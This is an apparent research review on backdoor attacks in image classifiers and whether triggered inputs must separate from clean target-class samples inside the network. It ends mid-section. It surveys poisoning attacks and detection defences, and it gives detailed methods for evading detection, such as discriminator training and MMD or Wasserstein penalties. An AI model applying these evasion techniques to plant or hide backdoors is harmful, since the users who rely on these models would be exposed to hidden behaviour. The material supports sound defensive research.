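# Does a working backdoor have to separate triggered inputs from clean target-class samples inside the network?

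## What a backdoor is and what "separation" means

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input carries a particular pattern, the trigger. On other inputs the model works as expected. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. A backdoored classifier assigns a picture with the trigger to a class the attacker chose in advance (the target class), whatever the picture's true class (the source class). Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, describe an early case in which Gu and colleagues added pictures of stop signs with a special sticker to a training set and labelled them as speed limits. The resulting classifier classified plain stop signs correctly and stickered ones as speed limits.

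Ordinary testing misses such a backdoor because only the attacker knows the trigger. Defenders therefore examine the network's internal computations. In most of the backdoored classifiers that researchers have examined, triggered inputs form their own cluster shortly before the output, separate from genuine members of the target class. A family of defences depends on finding that cluster. Researchers disagree about whether a backdoor must produce this separation or only tends to.

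### A red square on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images in each. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) added a small red square to a random 1% of these images and changed their label to class 0, "airplane". A network trained on the modified dataset learns to recognise airplanes, horses and ships, but also to associate the red square with "airplane". If the square is added to a photograph of a horse, the network classifies it as an airplane.

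The 500 altered images are payload samples. They all carry the trigger, and all but the fifty or so that already showed airplanes carry a false label. Khaddaj and colleagues count an attack as successful if the trigger works and performance on clean inputs hardly changes. The attack success rate (ASR) measures the first as the share of triggered test inputs that the model classifies as the target class. Clean accuracy measures the second as the model's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) report a similar patch attack on CIFAR-10 that needed only 150 payload samples for an ASR of 99.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.5%.

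An attacker's freedom depends on their access. In a poison-only attack, like the one above, the attacker alters part of the training data and the victim trains the model. In a training-controlled attack, the attacker trains the model and hands it over, so they can add a term to the loss (the quantity that training minimises) that penalises the separation a defender would look for. An attacker with still more access can skip training and write the backdoor into the weights of a finished model. Someone who only supplies data has to accept whatever internal arrangement the victim's ordinary training produces, so even if they cannot avoid separation, an attacker who chooses the loss or the weights may be able to.

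### Where defenders look

A classifier of this kind consists of a feature extractor followed by one linear layer. The feature extractor turns an image into a vector, its representation, which has 64 numbers in the small network Qi and colleagues used for their main tests and 1,280 in the largest. The linear layer has a weight vector w and a constant b for each class. It computes each class's score, w·z + b, from the representation z and outputs the class with the highest score. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) uses the same setup. Here, "representation" means this vector, at the penultimate layer, unless another layer is named.

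Each class thus has a region of the representation space with flat boundaries, and the network classifies a triggered horse image as an airplane exactly when its representation falls inside the airplane region. Representations of genuine airplane images usually fill only a small part of that region, so the triggered horse's representation can be close to them or far from them, and the network will still output "airplane".

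Defenders favour the last hidden layer because any effect of the trigger on the output has to pass through it. Poisoned images are also easier to detect there than in the raw pixels. Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of a set of handwritten digits and tried to separate poisoned from clean images by clustering. They got 58.6% accuracy on the pixels and close to 100% on the last hidden layer. They add that early layers encode low-level features that may only contribute noise. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, likewise failed to detect the poison in the pixels of CIFAR-10 images but succeeded on many of the network's later layers. They attribute this to training, which amplifies the trigger because the trigger alone predicts the label so well.

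### What "separated" can mean

Researchers use the word for several different things, and some of the disagreement comes from that.

Triggered inputs can be compared with clean samples of their own source class, and here separation follows almost from the definition of a backdoor. If a clean horse gets "horse" and the same horse with a red square gets "airplane", their representations lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary between those classes. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that reason in hidden vectors, states this as a formal proposition. It says that with a linear readout, if ASR and clean accuracy are both above zero, the difference between the two answers' weight vectors is a direction that separates at least one triggered representation from one clean one. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) measures the same kind of gap by subtracting the representation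 of a clean image from that of its triggered copy. This gap does not help a defender who has a set of images labelled "airplane" and wants to know which are really horses. That defender needs triggered inputs to differ from clean samples of the target class, and a boundary that separates both groups from clean horses does not make them differ from each other.

The two comparisons can also give different results in practice. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one target class and poisoned it with triggered 4s, 5s and 6s. The poisoned samples lay close to the clean 4s, 5s and 6s and well away from the target class.

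Separation also varies in whether finding it requires labels. Poisoned samples may form a cluster that an algorithm can find without knowing which samples are poisoned. A much weaker kind of separation is a boundary that can be drawn only once the samples are labeled. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, one can often fit a boundary between two small random sets, so it should count as separation only if it also holds on new samples.

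Between these extremes, whether the samples look separable depends a lot on the tool. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack whose trigger works on only one source class. The attack does this by adding regularization samples, which are training images that carry the trigger but keep their true label. Triggered and clean samples overlapped when the target class was projected onto its two main directions of variation. On a traffic-sign data set, activation clustering, a standard defence, wrongly flagged 77.5% of clean classes when set to catch 95% of infected ones. The paper's own method wrongly flagged 0.15% on the same kind of model. From the two-dimensional projection alone, the samples would have looked inseparable.

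Separation also depends on which triggered inputs one compares. A victim can inspect the poisoned training samples before deployment, but the attack uses triggered inputs at test time, and the two need not look alike inside the network. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used poisoned images with no visible trigger and no false label. The experimenters ran the spectral-signature defence on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and let it flag 135. For most pairs of classes it caught no poisoned images, which they attributed to little separation between the poison and the target class. That result doesn't show where the triggered test images fall. Some later attacks put a weaker trigger on the training images than on the test images, so the two may also differ inside the network.

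Finally, whether two groups are separated can depend on the layer. If triggered horses and clean airplanes had identical distributions of representations at an early layer, they would have identical distributions at every later one, because each layer computes its output from the one before. But two groups can be far apart at earlier layers and still merge at the penultimate layer. So blending in at the penultimate layer is a fairly lenient standard for a backdoor to meet.

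Here, latent separation means that triggered inputs and clean target-class samples occupy distinguishable regions of the representation space.

### How defences use the gap

Four defences recur throughout this literature. Each examines the representations of the training images that share a label to check whether they form one group or two.

Spectral signatures, Tran and colleagues' method, subtracts the class average from every representation and finds the direction along which the class varies most. It scores each sample by its squared distance from the average along that direction and removes the highest scorers, and the victim then retrains without them. It works if the poison causes this largest variation. In one experiment, with triggered cars labelled as cats, adding the poison raised the largest singular value (a measure of spread along the main direction) from about 1,017 to 1,884,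 and the next largest only from 892 to 1,031.

Tran and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition. Suppose a share ε of the target class is poison, and the variance of both the clean and the poisoned samples is at most σ² in every direction. Then removing outliers along the main direction catches essentially all the poison if the squared distance between the two group means is at least 6σ²/ε, so a smaller share of poison requires a wider gap. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives this share as p/(q+p), where q is the target class's original fraction of the data set and p is the poisoned fraction. For the red square, the share is 0.01/0.11, or about 9%, and the required distance is roughly 8σ. With the 150 payload samples of Qi and colleagues, the share drops to about 3% and the required distance rises to 14σ. The method may well catch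 poison at narrower gaps, but the proof does not cover those cases.

Activation clustering, from Chen and colleagues, compresses the representations of a class to about ten dimensions and splits them in two with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. K-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender still has to judge whether one of them is poisoned. One test is to compare their sizes. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, clean classes split roughly in half, or 70/30 at worst, while a class with 15% poison split 85/15. Another test is to retrain without the suspect cluster and see whether the new model gives its members a different label.

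SCAn, the method of Tang and colleagues, also uses the other classes. It treats a representation as the sum of a class-specific part and a variation part (pose, lighting) that has the same distribution in every class. A small clean data set is enough to estimate that variation. SCAn then tests whether one centre or two fits each class's representations better, and flags any class where two fit better by an unusually large margin.

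*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses the main weakness of the earlier spectral approach, which is that the direction of greatest variation may be a natural one, such as airplanes on the ground versus airplanes in the sky. It estimates the mean and spread of the clean samples with statistics that a few corrupted points cannot shift far, then rescales the space so that clean data vary equally in all directions. Samples that still stand out are probably poisoned. It was the strongest of the four methods in tests by Qi and colleagues, removing at least 96% of the payload samples in each of six standard attacks on CIFAR-10.

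All four date from 2018 to 2021, but newer work still relies on the assumption behind them. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the spectral method to models of program code. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) deliberately trains a model to be strongly biased towards the backdoor, then uses the two clusters in that model's latent space to identify clean target-class samples.

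### Measuring it

The elimination rate is the share of payload samples that a defence finds and removes. It depends on the defence as much as on the network. In tests by Qi and colleagues, one attack whose trigger changes from image to image had an elimination rate of 0% under activation clustering and 100% under SPECTRE. A low elimination rate for a single defence is therefore weak evidence that the payload samples overlap with clean target-class samples.

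The silhouette score measures separation more directly. For each sample, let a be its mean distance to the other members of its own cluster and b its mean distance to the members of the other cluster. The score is (b − a)/max(a, b), averaged over the samples, and a value near 0 means that the clusters overlap. Qi and colleagues compute it from the true split into poisoned and clean samples and get 0.47 for the patch attack. Chen and colleagues compute it from the clusters that k-means found, as a defender would have to, and suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 for treating a class as suspect. The two sets of numbers are not directly comparable because they come from different ways of grouping the samples.

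The adjusted Rand index compares a clustering with the correct answer. A score of 1 means that the clusters reproduce the clean/poisoned split perfectly, and 0 means that they do no better than chance. The score can be near 0 even when the poison is easy to separate, if the algorithm divided the class along some natural difference. *EntropyScan* (2026), which adapts activation clustering to models that handle both images and text, uses the index slightly differently. It clusters features from a suspect model and a clean reference model, and treats agreement with the known labels as the sign of a backdoor.

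Researchers hold three positions on whether a backdoor requires separation. The first is that separation is unavoidable. On this view, to classify a triggered horse as an airplane while still classifying clean horses as horses, the network must compute something that real airplanes lack, and this must show in its internal representation. The second is that separation is a by-product of ordinary training on poisoned data, which favours a strong, separate response to the trigger even though the backdoor could work without one. The third is that an attacker can avoid separation, but doing so has drawbacks, mainly that some triggered inputs no longer reach the target class.

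## The case that a backdoor forces separation

The case starts from how regularly separation appears. Before Qi and colleagues tried to break the pattern, they checked how well it held across six published attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 150 poisoned samples, or 0.3% of the training set. The attacks differ a lot. BadNet stamps a small patch on the image, and Blend overlays a faint picture on the whole image. Dynamic and ISSBA generate a new trigger for every image. CL alters only images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. TaCT, from Tang and colleagues, is source-specific, meaning its trigger works on images from only one class.

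| Attack | ASR | Silhouette score | Poison removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.9% | 0.47 | 100% |
| Dynamic | 97.5% | 0.44 | 99.8% |
| CL | 93.6% | 0.40 | 100% |
| ISSBA | 95.3% | 0.39 | 100% |
| TaCT | 96.5% | 0.29 | 100% |
| Blend | 89.0% | 0.26 | 96.4% |

SPECTRE discarded only about 0.2% of the clean samples along with the poison, and models retrained on the remaining data had an ASR below 8%. The removal rates are slightly optimistic because Qi and colleagues trained each model with and without data augmentation (random flips and crops) and kept whichever result was better for the defender, although a real defender would not know which to choose.

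Poisoning fewer images did not hide the attacks from SPECTRE. When Blend used only 50 poisoned samples, SPECTRE still removed 84% of them, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 89.0% to 69.7%. When TaCT used 50 payload samples, its ASR stayed high at 93.9%, but SPECTRE removed all 50.

Triggered inputs also separated from the clean target class in three other attacks with more elaborate triggers. WaNet warps the image slightly, Refool imitates a reflection in glass, and SIG adds a wave pattern. This evidence is weaker because it consists of two-dimensional plots without scores, and because the attacks needed a 2% poison rate to work at all, nearly seven times the rate in the table. A higher rate tends to make poisoned samples easier to find.

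Triggered samples also separated from clean ones when the target class was more varied. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", so that the clean samples would spread out more, and planted triggered cars in it. Their method removed all the poisoned cars in every run. More recently, *Two Sides of the Same Coin* reports two clusters in a model trained on CIFAR-10 with Blend, the attack with the weakest separation in the table.

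There are exceptions. On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign images, SPECTRE removed none of the poison from Blend, Dynamic or TaCT. The older spectral-signature method removed between 71% and 97.5% of it, but also threw out 18% of the clean samples. The spectral-signature test in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* failed for most pairs of classes even though it was given the poisoned class, and in its best case it found almost half of the poisoned images. Qi and colleagues later designed two attacks, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, to suppress the separation. Still, separation is the normal result for attacks not designed to suppress it, even with very different triggers, so it is reasonable to look for a common cause.

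### Two explanations

Qi and colleagues offer two explanations, which they describe as heuristic and complementary. One comes from Tran and colleagues. A picture of a horse with a red square added still contains legs, a mane and probably some grass, all of which are evidence for "horse". To output "airplane", the network needs a trigger signal strong enough to outweigh that evidence. Training favors a strong signal because the trigger reliably predicts the label. The signal appears only in triggered inputs, so it separates them from clean airplane images.

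The linear layer determines exactly how strong the signal has to be. The network scores "airplane" above "horse" when (w_a − w_h)·z + (b_a − b_h) is positive, where z is the representation and w and b are the weights and constants of the two classes. For a clean horse this quantity is negative, say −m. If adding the square moves the representation by a vector δ, (w_a − w_h)·δ must exceed m for the attack to work. A network that leaves the horse features unchanged and adds a large trigger component will satisfy this. No clean airplane produces the resulting vector, because it contains both horse features and a very strong trigger signal.

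Tran and colleagues' own results fit the explanation that a strong signal makes an attack both more effective and easier to remove. In the eight runs of their main experiment that used 250 poisoned images, four attacks had an ASR above 97%, and the defence removed all of their poisoned images. The other four had an ASR below 90%, and the defence left 7, 10, 24 and 57 poisoned images. The runs used different triggers and pairs of classes, so this is only a correlation.

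However, the inequality requires only that δ carry the representation across a boundary. The explanation also assumes that the horse features stay in place and that δ is longer than necessary, but the inequality requires neither. With ten classes there are nine such inequalities, and a correctly classified clean airplane satisfies all nine. A δ that moves the horse's representation exactly onto that airplane's would therefore work as well as one that overshoots. The strong-signal account explains why a network that adds a trigger signal to the image's ordinary features will separate the two groups, but it does not rule out a network that replaces those features.

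The other explanation is that the network learns a shortcut. Recognising airplanes by their wings and recognising them by a red square are nearly unrelated tasks, and the easiest way to fit the payload samples is a separate rule that uses the trigger and ignores the rest of the image. Nothing in training then pulls triggered horses and real airplanes together, so they end up in different places inside the network. This is a weaker argument than one showing that something must keep them apart.

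TaCT is an awkward case for the shortcut account. A rule based on the trigger alone would misclassify its regularization samples, so the network has to combine the trigger with the image's content. TaCT's silhouette score is indeed the second lowest in the table, but SPECTRE found all of its poisoned samples. Either separation does not require a pure shortcut, or the network learns something close to one despite the regularization samples.

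### A one-neuron model with an exact solution

Both explanations are informal. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, analyse a model small enough to solve exactly. Its data consist of two clouds of normally distributed points, one for each class, centred at μ and −μ. The attacker takes a small fraction π of the first class, shifts those points by a distance α in a trigger direction v and gives them the label of the second class. The classifier is a single neuron:

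f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The sign of f determines the class, and the weights are fit by least squares. If β is zero, the model is an ordinary linear classifier. Otherwise, the neuron also responds to the square of a feature, the input's position along a direction u.

Without poison, the best value of β is zero. In the main case, where the trigger direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes, poison makes β negative, by an amount proportional to π and to the square of the trigger's strength. Inputs far out along u then get a push towards the target class. The strength of this effect depends on the overlap between u and the trigger. If they are at right angles, β stays at zero whatever the attacker does, so poison turns a neuron into a trigger detector only if the neuron's feature points at least partly along the trigger.

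The detector makes the attack much easier. Its push on a triggered input grows with α⁴, compared with α² in a linear classifier. An attacker using 100 times fewer poisoned samples needs a trigger ten times stronger against the linear classifier, but only about 3.2 times stronger against the neuron with a learned feature. On synthetic data with 1% poison and a trigger strength of 5, the attack success rate was 70% with the detector and 33% without it. Clean accuracy was 93% in both cases, and the theory predicts no loss in clean accuracy to first order in π.

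The main analysis fixes u as the direction with the greatest overlap with the trigger instead of learning it. This is a fairly mild idealization. When Seddik and Seddik trained all the parameters together, the learned direction had 95% of the maximum overlap for a moderate trigger and 64% for a very strong one.

I think this result most naturally suggests that learning features from poisoned data builds a component dedicated to the trigger, as both informal explanations propose. But the paper measures accuracy and ASR, not the distance between triggered and clean target-class inputs. In this model, the two groups are also separated before any learning, because the attacker puts the triggered points around μ + αv while the clean target points lie around −μ, and the neuron takes those coordinates directly as input. A deep network has many layers between the input and the decision, and any of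 them could move the two groups closer together. Finding a trigger detector somewhere in the network therefore doesn't establish what later layers do with its output.

### The argument step by step

The case for forced separation is a chain of four claims:

1. The output depends on whether the trigger is present.
2. So some layer encodes the trigger.
3. So the last hidden layer shows it.
4. So triggered inputs stand apart from the target class there.

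A backdoored network's output depends on the trigger by definition, but it has to do so only for inputs outside the target class, since an airplane with a red square on it gets "airplane" either way. The dependence also has to come from the planted behaviour. Seddik and Seddik note that a trigger pointing towards the target class can flip the output of an unpoisoned classifier, and they do not count this as a backdoor.

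Some layer encodes the trigger, because the pixels contain it and a network cannot respond to information it has already discarded. But once a layer represents the input as an airplane, later layers can discard what led to that result, whether it was a pair of wings or a red square.

The claim about the last hidden layer is therefore true when comparing a horse with the square to the same horse without it. Their representations must differ because they get different answers, and the formal proposition in *Thinking Wrong in Silence* concerns pairs of this kind. The claim is doubtful when comparing triggered inputs to clean target-class samples, because the last layer only has to show the trigger's effect on the answer, not the trigger itself.

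In that paper's experiments, probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's hidden vectors, distinguished triggered inputs from clean ones perfectly in every setting, even when the experimenters trained the model to defeat the probe. This is probably the best recent evidence that a backdoor forces separation, and it is a reason to doubt that separation is easy to remove. However, the experiments covered only particular models and one kind of countermeasure, and the paper's proof does not cover these results.

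There is also evidence that the trigger does not always show most clearly in the last layer. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) measured the angle between the feature vectors of poisoned and benign target-class samples at each layer. The difference tended to peak at what the paper calls a critical layer, at or near the layer that contributes most to classifying benign samples correctly. A defender who checks only the last hidden layer may therefore miss the layer where the difference is largest.

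The final claim fails. It moves from "the last layer distinguishes a triggered horse from a clean horse" to "the last layer distinguishes a triggered horse from an airplane". The first statement follows from the network giving those two inputs different answers. The network gives a triggered horse and an airplane the same answer, so that reasoning doesn't support the second statement. Defence theory often just assumes this step. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026), which proposes a defence for models that learn a series of tasks, formally assumes that the clean and poisoned samples of a contaminated class have separate centres. It justifies this on the grounds that backdoor samples are expected to form distinguishable patterns during training, which is an empirical expectation and not a consequence of the definition of a backdoor.

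### How much separation the definition forces

One can calculate how far apart the groups have to be using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. The difference in probability for any particular event is therefore a lower bound on the distance.

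The useful event here is "the representation falls in the airplane region", meaning that the linear layer outputs "airplane". For triggered horses its probability is the ASR. For clean horses it is the false-positive rate, the share of clean horses that the network mistakes for airplanes. For clean airplanes it is the network's accuracy on airplanes. This gives two bounds:

- distance from clean source-class inputs ≥ ASR − false-positive rate
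- distance from clean target-class inputs ≥ |ASR − target-class accuracy|

A successful backdoor forces near-total separation between triggered inputs and clean inputs from their source class. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, BadNet had an attack success rate of 99.9% and a clean accuracy of 91.5%. They do not report how often clean horses are classified as airplanes, but if the 8.5% of errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the rate is about 0.9%, and the distance between triggered and clean horses is at least 0.99. Even if every misclassified horse were classified as an airplane, the distance would be at least 0.91.

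The bound for the target class, airplanes, is much smaller. Using overall clean accuracy to approximate accuracy on airplanes, it is 0.999 − 0.915, or 0.084. The actual accuracy on airplanes may differ by a few points, which would shift the bound by the same amount. The same calculation gives bounds between 0.015 (CL) and 0.057 (Dynamic) for the other five attacks in the table.

A total variation distance of 0.084 is small. For any detector that examines one representation at a time, the share of triggered inputs it catches can exceed the share of clean airplanes it wrongly flags by at most this distance. If the distance were exactly 0.084, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of clean airplanes could catch at most 13.4% of the triggered horses.

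Real BadNet models are far above this floor. Qi and colleagues set SPECTRE to remove 1.5 times as many samples as were poisoned, which meant 225 from the class it ranked most suspicious. These included all 150 poisoned samples and about 75 clean ones, or 1.5% of the class. Because SPECTRE removed 100% of one group and 1.5% of the other, the distance between them is about 0.985 in the training data. The definition of a backdoor accounts for only 0.084 of that distance, so the other 0.9 must have another cause.

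The bound is probably even lower for a defender who inspects training data, because large networks can fit their training sets almost perfectly. If the network gives the label "airplane" to nearly all the payload samples and nearly all the clean airplanes it trained on, the two rates are about equal and the bound is close to zero. So the definition guarantees almost nothing to defences that cluster training samples, even though these defences have worked well on most attacks.

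The low bound matters because a network can, in principle, reach it. Suppose a clean classifier has an added component that checks for the red square. When there is no square, the component passes the usual representation to the linear layer. When there is one, it substitutes a random draw from the representations of clean airplanes, using the fine noise in the pixels as its source of randomness. Triggered horses then have the same distribution as clean airplanes at the last hidden layer, and the ASR equals the accuracy on airplanes. To reach BadNet's ASR of 99.9%, the component could draw almost entirely from airplanes that the network classifies correctly, and the distance would be 0.084. A large enough network could approximate this function, but ordinary training on poisoned data seems unlikely to produce it.

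The one-neuron model contains a less contrived example. Seddik and Seddik consider a limit in which the poisoned fraction π shrinks towards zero while the trigger grows, with πA⁴ held constant, where A is the trigger's strength measured in units of the noise in the data. In this limit, the scores f(x) of triggered inputs and of clean target inputs are normally distributed with the same spread. Their means are equal when πA⁴ = 8S², where S is the distance of each class centre from the midpoint, in the same units as A. At that value the two distributions are identical, and the ASR equals the clean accuracy (93.3% when S is 1.5). Meanwhile, the triggered inputs move ever further from the clean ones along the trigger direction. If the score is treated as a last layer containing a single number, the backdoor works as well as the classifier itself, with complete separation at the input and none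 at the last layer. An infinitely strong trigger isn't a practical attack, but the example shows that adding up a few terms can erase the difference without any special component.

As noted earlier, two groups with identical representations at one layer stay identical at every later layer. A similar limit applies to groups whose representations partly overlap. The total variation distance between triggered horses and clean airplanes cannot increase from one layer to the next, because any event at the later layer has the same probability as the set of earlier vectors that lead to it.

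This is consistent with Tran and colleagues' finding that poison they could not detect in the pixels became detectable in later layers, because a network can make a difference much easier to find without increasing it. The difference was already in the pixels, as a small mark among thousands of values that vary for other reasons, but their statistical method could not pick it out. Training rearranged the space so that the mark became a main direction of variation. That kind of rearrangement does not affect total variation, but silhouette scores, spectral scores and the angles in the layer-wise analysis depend on it heavily.

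The argument that a backdoor forces separation runs from the early layers to the last one, but an early difference between triggered inputs and clean target-class samples isn't guaranteed to survive, apart from the gap between attack success rate and target-class accuracy. The argument also needs the premise that training tends to carry the source-class features, or an oversized trigger signal, all the way to the last hidden layer. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025), a study of backdoors in speech language models, likewise describes separability as emerging from training, even though poisoned and target samples receive the same classification.

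## The case that separation is a by-product of ordinary training

In a BadNet model trained on CIFAR-10, a backdoor by definition requires less than a tenth of the distance found between triggered inputs and clean target-class samples. Researchers who regard separation as a by-product attribute the rest to the training procedure. The clearest illustration of their position is a pair of networks that give the same answer to every input but arrange their representations differently.

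### One function, two networks

Suppose two numbers describe an image completely. The first, x, summarizes its content and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +2 for the source class and −2 for the target class. The second, t, is 1 if the image carries the trigger and 0 otherwise. The network computes the score x − 4t and outputs the target class when the score is negative.

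Without the trigger, the score is x, and an image from either class has a 97.7% chance of falling on its own side of zero. The trigger moves a source-class image's score from around +2 to around −2, so the score has a 97.7% chance of being negative. Clean accuracy and ASR are therefore both 97.7%.

In network A, the last hidden layer holds the pair (x, t), and the linear layer computes x − 4t from it. Triggered inputs all have t = 1 and clean inputs all have t = 0, so a defender who plots the pairs sees two groups that never overlap. Network B does the subtraction one layer earlier, so its last hidden layer holds only x − 4t, which the linear layer passes on. In that layer, triggered source-class inputs have a normal distribution with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, exactly the distribution of clean target-class inputs. The total variation distance between the two groups is 1 in network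 A and 0 in network B.

Both networks compute the same function, so the backdoor's behaviour does not determine whether triggered inputs separate from clean target-class samples inside the network.

When the trigger is added to images that already belong to the target class, however, network B moves their scores from around −2 to around −6. They still receive the target label, but a defender would notice them because clean target-class images almost never have scores near −6. The attacker can fix this with a network that maps a triggered input to −|x| and a clean one to x. Triggered images from both classes then have the same distribution, because the sign of x no longer matters. Their scores are all negative, so the ASR is 100%. They differ from clean target-class inputs only because 2.3% of the clean ones have a positive score, which the network misclassifies. The distance is therefore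 2.3%, the minimum that the total variation bound allows.

Ordinary training minimises a loss that depends on the outputs. Networks A and B have the same outputs and so the same loss on any data set (ignoring any penalty on the size of the weights). The loss therefore doesn't favour the merged arrangement, and training can reduce it by moving away from that arrangement. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the label it was given. Payload samples carry the target label, so their loss falls if the trigger shifts the score by more than 4. A larger shift does not change the loss on clean images, which have t = 0. With a shift of 6, the ASR rises to 99.997%, but triggered source-class inputs now centre on −4, and their distance from clean target-class inputs is 68%. In this example, the oversized trigger signal that Tran and colleagues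 described comes from the loss function, and the backdoor works without it.

If this account also holds for real networks, an attacker who adds a loss term that rewards overlap should get a model with much less separation and almost the same ASR. Several groups have tried this, though not all made the same representations overlap.

### Training against a discriminator

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, put a white square in the corner of 5% of the training images and gave them the target label. They used two standard image networks, VGG and DenseNet, on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs of GTSRB. After ordinary training, they continued training with a second network, a discriminator, which learns to classify the first network's representations as clean or triggered. The classifier's loss is its usual loss minus a multiple of the discriminator's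 loss, so it falls when the discriminator makes mistakes. The two networks train in alternation, so whenever the discriminator detects a difference between the groups, the classifier's weights shift to reduce it.

Tan and Shokri then ran activation clustering and compared the clusters with the true clean/poisoned split using the adjusted Rand index. They also ran the spectral-signature defence, which removed 1.5 times as many samples as were poisoned. The last column of the table follows from the number of samples removed and their counts of the poisoned samples that remained.

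| Network and data | Rand index, ordinary training | Rand index, with discriminator | Poison removed by spectral signatures, with discriminator | Clean target-class samples removed, with discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.979 | 0.182 | 37% | about 51% |
| DenseNet, GTSRB | 0.997 | 0.271 | 32% | nearly all |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.0006 | 53% | about 43% |
| VGG, GTSRB | 0.997 | 0.642 | 46% | 85–90% |

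Triggered and clean samples look close to merged only in VGG on CIFAR-10. Its clusters are unrelated to the poison, and the spectral defence removed clean and poisoned samples at similar rates. Tan and Shokri also report training this combination against the discriminator more than thirty times as long as any other. They needed the extra training to defeat a different defence, but it may also explain some of the difference in the Rand index.

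Poisoned and clean samples are much less merged in the traffic-sign models. In VGG on GTSRB, the two groups are of similar size, so a Rand index of 0.642 means that the clusters match the true split for about 90% of the samples. In DenseNet on GTSRB, the spectral defence removed nearly all the clean samples and kept two thirds of the poisoned ones, so the samples left for retraining were almost all poisoned. The defence failed completely because the clean samples had become the outliers. The spectral score still separated the groups, but in the opposite direction from the one the defence assumes.

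Tan and Shokri report ASRs, often cited by other papers, of 74.3% to 96.2% after activation clustering and 89.9% to 97.3% after spectral signatures. These figures come from new models that they trained in the ordinary way on the data each defence left behind. They show that enough poison survived the filter to plant a backdoor again, but they don't measure how well the backdoor worked in the merged model. For the merged model, Tan and Shokri only plot the ASR, for VGG on CIFAR-10, as they prune more and more neurons, and they don't state a starting value. The backdoor clearly worked, because they had to prune until clean accuracy fell to 20% to remove it, but their experiment can't show how much the merging reduced ASR.

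They also tried a simpler attack on one defence, which removes the neurons whose average activation changes most when the trigger is present. They trained the model to shrink those neurons' activations while keeping the signal intact. On DenseNet with GTSRB, the defence had removed the original backdoor while lowering clean accuracy by about 8 points, but it could not remove the modified one. Rescaling a neuron does not change the total variation distance between clean and triggered inputs, so an attack can defeat a defence that depends on activation scale without making the two groups more alike.

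The discriminator compares triggered inputs with clean inputs of every class, and these two groups can't have the same distribution while the backdoor works. Nearly all triggered inputs must fall in the target class's region, but on CIFAR-10 only about a tenth of clean inputs do, so the discriminator can always recognise most clean inputs by their class. Within the target region, however, triggered inputs can become indistinguishable from clean ones if both have the same distribution there. Nearly all clean inputs in that region are genuine members of the target class, so in the ideal case the method does produce the overlap a defender would worry about, between triggered inputs and clean target-class inputs.

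### Penalising the distance directly

An attacker can also skip the discriminator and add a measure of the distance between the two groups to the loss, as Doan and colleagues did in 2021 with the sliced Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance is roughly the average distance the points of one group have to move to match the other group. It is hard to compute in many dimensions, so the sliced version projects both groups onto random lines and averages the distances along them. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022) describes the attack as a way to hide from defences such as activation clustering.

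*An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the objective for training a trigger generator, which adds noise to each image. The generator minimises the classification loss on the triggered images plus the distance between the representations of all clean images and those of the same images with the trigger. The classifier learns to give the noisy images their new label. As with Tan and Shokri's discriminator, the comparison covers every class, but this is worse for the attacker here because the Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart points are.

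In the two-number example, clean inputs form one hump around +2 and another around −2, while triggered inputs have to stay below zero. The arrangement of triggered inputs with the smallest Wasserstein distance to the clean inputs puts half of them around −2 and the other half just below zero, as close as possible to the hump at +2. Few clean target-class inputs lie just below zero, so a defender could find the second half. The classification loss counteracts this by pushing triggered inputs away from the boundary and towards high confidence, but not necessarily towards the target class's own samples. An attacker who wants overlap with the target class has to use a penalty that measures distance to target-class samples.

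Xia, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Backdoor Attacks with Multi-Level MMD Regularization*, first measured separation in ordinary backdoored networks. Their 96 cases combined four kinds of trigger, four architectures, two data sets (CIFAR-10 and the face photographs of CelebA) and three layers in each network, the last being the final hidden layer. In each case they used three distance measures to compare the clean target class with itself, with triggered test inputs and with the nearest other class. In about 70% of cases, the triggered inputs were further from the target class than the nearest other class was by all three measures.

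Xia and colleagues then trained new networks with a penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between triggered inputs and clean target-class samples at all three layers. MMD compares how similar points are within each group with how similar they are across the groups. With a suitable similarity function, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

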